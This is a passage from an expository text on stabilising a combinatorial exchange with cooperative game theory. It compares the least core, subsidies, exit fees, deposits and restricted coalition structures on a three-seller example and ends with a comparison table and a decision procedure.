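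The funder should cap the subsidy before bidding starts, because false bids can increase it. Suppose seller 3 adds a false bid of 11 for A and C together and another of 11 for B and C together. Satisfying every group now appears to require (12 + 11 + 11)/2 = 17, so the subsidy rises from 3 to 5. Seller 3's payoff also rises by 2, from 3 to 5, whereas the same bids would raise it by 1.33 under the nucleolus.

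### Charging groups that leave

An exit fee can replace the subsidy. *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games* (Zick, Polukarov and Jennings, 2013) treats ε as a tax on leaving, as Young and colleagues do. With a fee of 2, payoffs of 6, 4 and 2 are fully stable. If the fee works, nobody pays it, whereas the funder has to pay a subsidy every time. The fee is also smaller than the subsidy, since Bachrach and colleagues prove that, when the core is empty, the cost of stability is at least *n*/(*n* − 1) times the smallest ε.

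Liu, Qi and Xu (2018), in *Simultaneous penalization and subsidization for stabilizing grand cooperation*, combine the two. For each possible penalty *z*, they calculate the smallest subsidy that still satisfies everyone. In the three-seller exchange, the penalty lowers the claims of the trading groups to 12 − *z*, 10 − *z* and 8 − *z*. With weights of one half, the total needed is 15 − 1.5*z*, so

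subsidy = 3 − 1.5*z*, for *z* from 0 to 2.

A penalty of 1 halves the subsidy to 1.5 and gives the sellers 6.5, 4.5 and 2.5. If non-traders may receive nothing, a penalty of *z* leaves a subsidy of 6 − 2*z*, so the penalty must reach 3 to eliminate it.

It is hard to collect a fee from people who have left, so the organiser could take a deposit from each seller and keep it if the seller trades privately. Every private deal in the exchange needs two sellers, so deposits of 1 each create a penalty of 2. Deposits from buyers are less reliable, because a buyer who plans a private deal might never register. Deposits also don't work against a seller who refuses to pay one and stays out of the auction.

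A regulator may be able to charge for every transfer instead. Qi's *Cooperative Game Models for Scheduling Problems* gives an example in which participants share machines that cost 9.5 each to activate. Raising the charge to 10 also makes leaving the group more expensive. The group still needs a subsidy of 1, which the extra revenue from its two machines exactly covers. In the three-seller exchange, a regulator could charge 2 to register any trade and return the money to the participants if the trade came from the auction. Each private deal would then be worth 2 less, while the auction would still have 12 to share.

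The fee need not be the same for every group. Zick and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient fees charge each blocking coalition its excess and charge the others nothing. At payoffs of 6, 6 and 0, the fees would be 4 for the AC buyer's group and 2 for the BC buyer's group. But targeted fees can make almost any division stable. For example, a fee of 8 on the BC buyer's group would stabilise a division that gives all 12 to seller 1. Stability then no longer justifies the payments, so the organiser should choose the smallest workable fee instead of raising it to defend payments already chosen.

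Private deals may be worth less even without a fee because partners are unreliable. Zick and colleagues also consider coalitions whose members might drop out. Suppose the auction enforces its own trade, but each member of a private group has an independent 7.2% chance of dropping out. All three members of a trading group stay only about 80% of the time, so the group's expected value falls by about a fifth. Payoffs of 5.6, 4 and 2.4 then satisfy every coalition without a fee or a subsidy.

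### Which groups can be ignored

An organiser who limits the size of the coalitions considered, as Bichler and Waldherr do, must be careful about which groups this ignores. Every trade in the three-seller exchange needs three participants, so stability against pairs rules out only negative payoffs. Giving all 12 to seller 1 would pass, although sellers 2 and 3 and the BC buyer could gain 8 by leaving together.

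A limit on group size is informative only if it includes the groups that could carry out the main competing trades. Buying a package from *m* separate owners takes *m* + 1 participants, so the organiser should look at the bids before choosing the limit. Larger groups may still matter, as they did in Bichler and Waldherr's tests with airport slots.

Limiting the size of the groups considered can remove a misleading result. Combining two separate copies of the three-seller exchange raised the smallest ε from 2 to 4 only because two unrelated deals, each worth an extra 2, were counted as one. If the organiser considers only groups of at most three, the smallest ε is 2 again, which is a better guide to whether any one deal will happen.

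The semicore used by Besson Niebles and colleagues considers only single participants and groups of everyone but one. They chose it after talking to a logistics expert from the farmers' association. The two kinds of group correspond to two complaints among the farmers. Some thought they would be better off delivering alone, and some thought that particular members cost the others too much.

The semicore is a poor fit for the three-seller exchange, where the groups most likely to gain by leaving have three of the six participants. It is still empty, but an ε of 2/3 is now enough. Each participant gets its VCG payoff plus 2/3, which gives the sellers 4.67, 2.67 and 0.67, the AB buyer 2.67, and the other buyers 0.67 each. The AC and BC buyers' groups could then gain 4 each by leaving, twice as much as in the least core. The semicore would also understate the subsidy needed, because it requires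 only 0.8, and every trading group could still gain by leaving.

Other restrictions depend on who can deal with whom. Suppose each participant in the exchange can negotiate only with the people they might trade with. The links form a ring, and each trading group is still connected, so the core remains empty. If the BC buyer and seller 3 cannot deal with each other, the ring becomes a line, and the BC buyer's group can no longer form without outsiders. Meir and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Demange that the core is never empty when the links contain no ring and separate coalitions never lose by merging. With the line, payoffs of 10, 2 and 0 for the sellers are in the restricted core.

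These payments depend heavily on the BC buyer and seller 3 having no link. If the two find an intermediary, their group can gain 6, three times the most any group could gain in the least core. A ban that the organiser can enforce is a good reason to ignore a group, as Jeong argued for refusals to pay, but a guess that two firms will not talk to each other is a much weaker reason.

In *The Unbinding Core for Coalitional Form Games*, Abe and Funaki (2018) count a deviation only if every possible division after leaving would be profitable. This rule makes sense if people must leave before they can agree on how to share the gains. But in an exchange it could dismiss every group deal, because some division of the new gains would leave one member with nothing. The rule is too weak for participants who can sign a contract before they leave.

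### A decision procedure

The table compares the main options in the three-seller exchange. The AB buyer pays 12 in every case.

| Option | Payoffs of sellers 1, 2 and 3 | Outside money | Most a group could gain by leaving | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least core | 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 2 | No money, and private deals are costly |
| Smallest ε with nothing for non-traders | 7, 5, 0 | 0 | 3 | The same, but every payment needs a trade |
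| Subsidy | 7, 5, 3 | 3 | 0 | A funder wants a fully stable outcome |
| Subsidy with nothing for non-traders | 10, 8, 0 | 6 | 0 | The same, but every payment needs a trade |
| Exit fee of 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 after the fee | The organiser can detect and charge private deals |
| Exit fee of 1 and a subsidy | 6.5, 4.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 after the fee | Money and powers are both limited |
| Ban on deals between seller 3 and the BC buyer | 10, 2, 0 | 0 | 0, or 6 if the ban fails | The ban is easy to enforce |

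An organiser can choose among them by answering five questions:

1. Must non-traders receive nothing? This comes first because it changes both ε and the subsidy. If the answer is yes, the organiser should use the figures of 3 and 6 instead of 2 and 3.
2. Can a contract or law prevent some deals? If so, the organiser should leave out only the coalitions it can reliably stop, and test the core again. If the core is no longer empty, ordinary core payments are enough.
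3. Would organising a private deal cost at least ε? If so, least-core payments are already stable, and a subsidy would achieve nothing more.
4. If leaving costs less than ε, is outside money available? A subsidy can cover the gap, and so can an exit fee if the organiser has the power to collect one. With neither, the organiser should use the least core and publish ε, so that participants know how large the remaining incentive is.
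5. Do the rules have to produce a single answer? If so, the organiser should announce the nucleolus or the least-squares rule before the auction. A subsidy does not remove this choice. In the exchange with item D, the sellers of A, B and C would get 7, 5 and 3, but D could still sell for anything from 0 to 6. Applying the nucleolus after adding the subsidy sets the price at 3.

Suppose non-traders may be paid, no law prevents private deals, and each deal would cost 1 to organise. Full stability then requires a subsidy of 1.5. If the funder offers only 1, the sellers can receive 6.33, 4.33 and 2.33, but each trading group could still gain 0.33 from a private deal after paying to organise it. A deposit of 0.17 from each seller would remove that gain.
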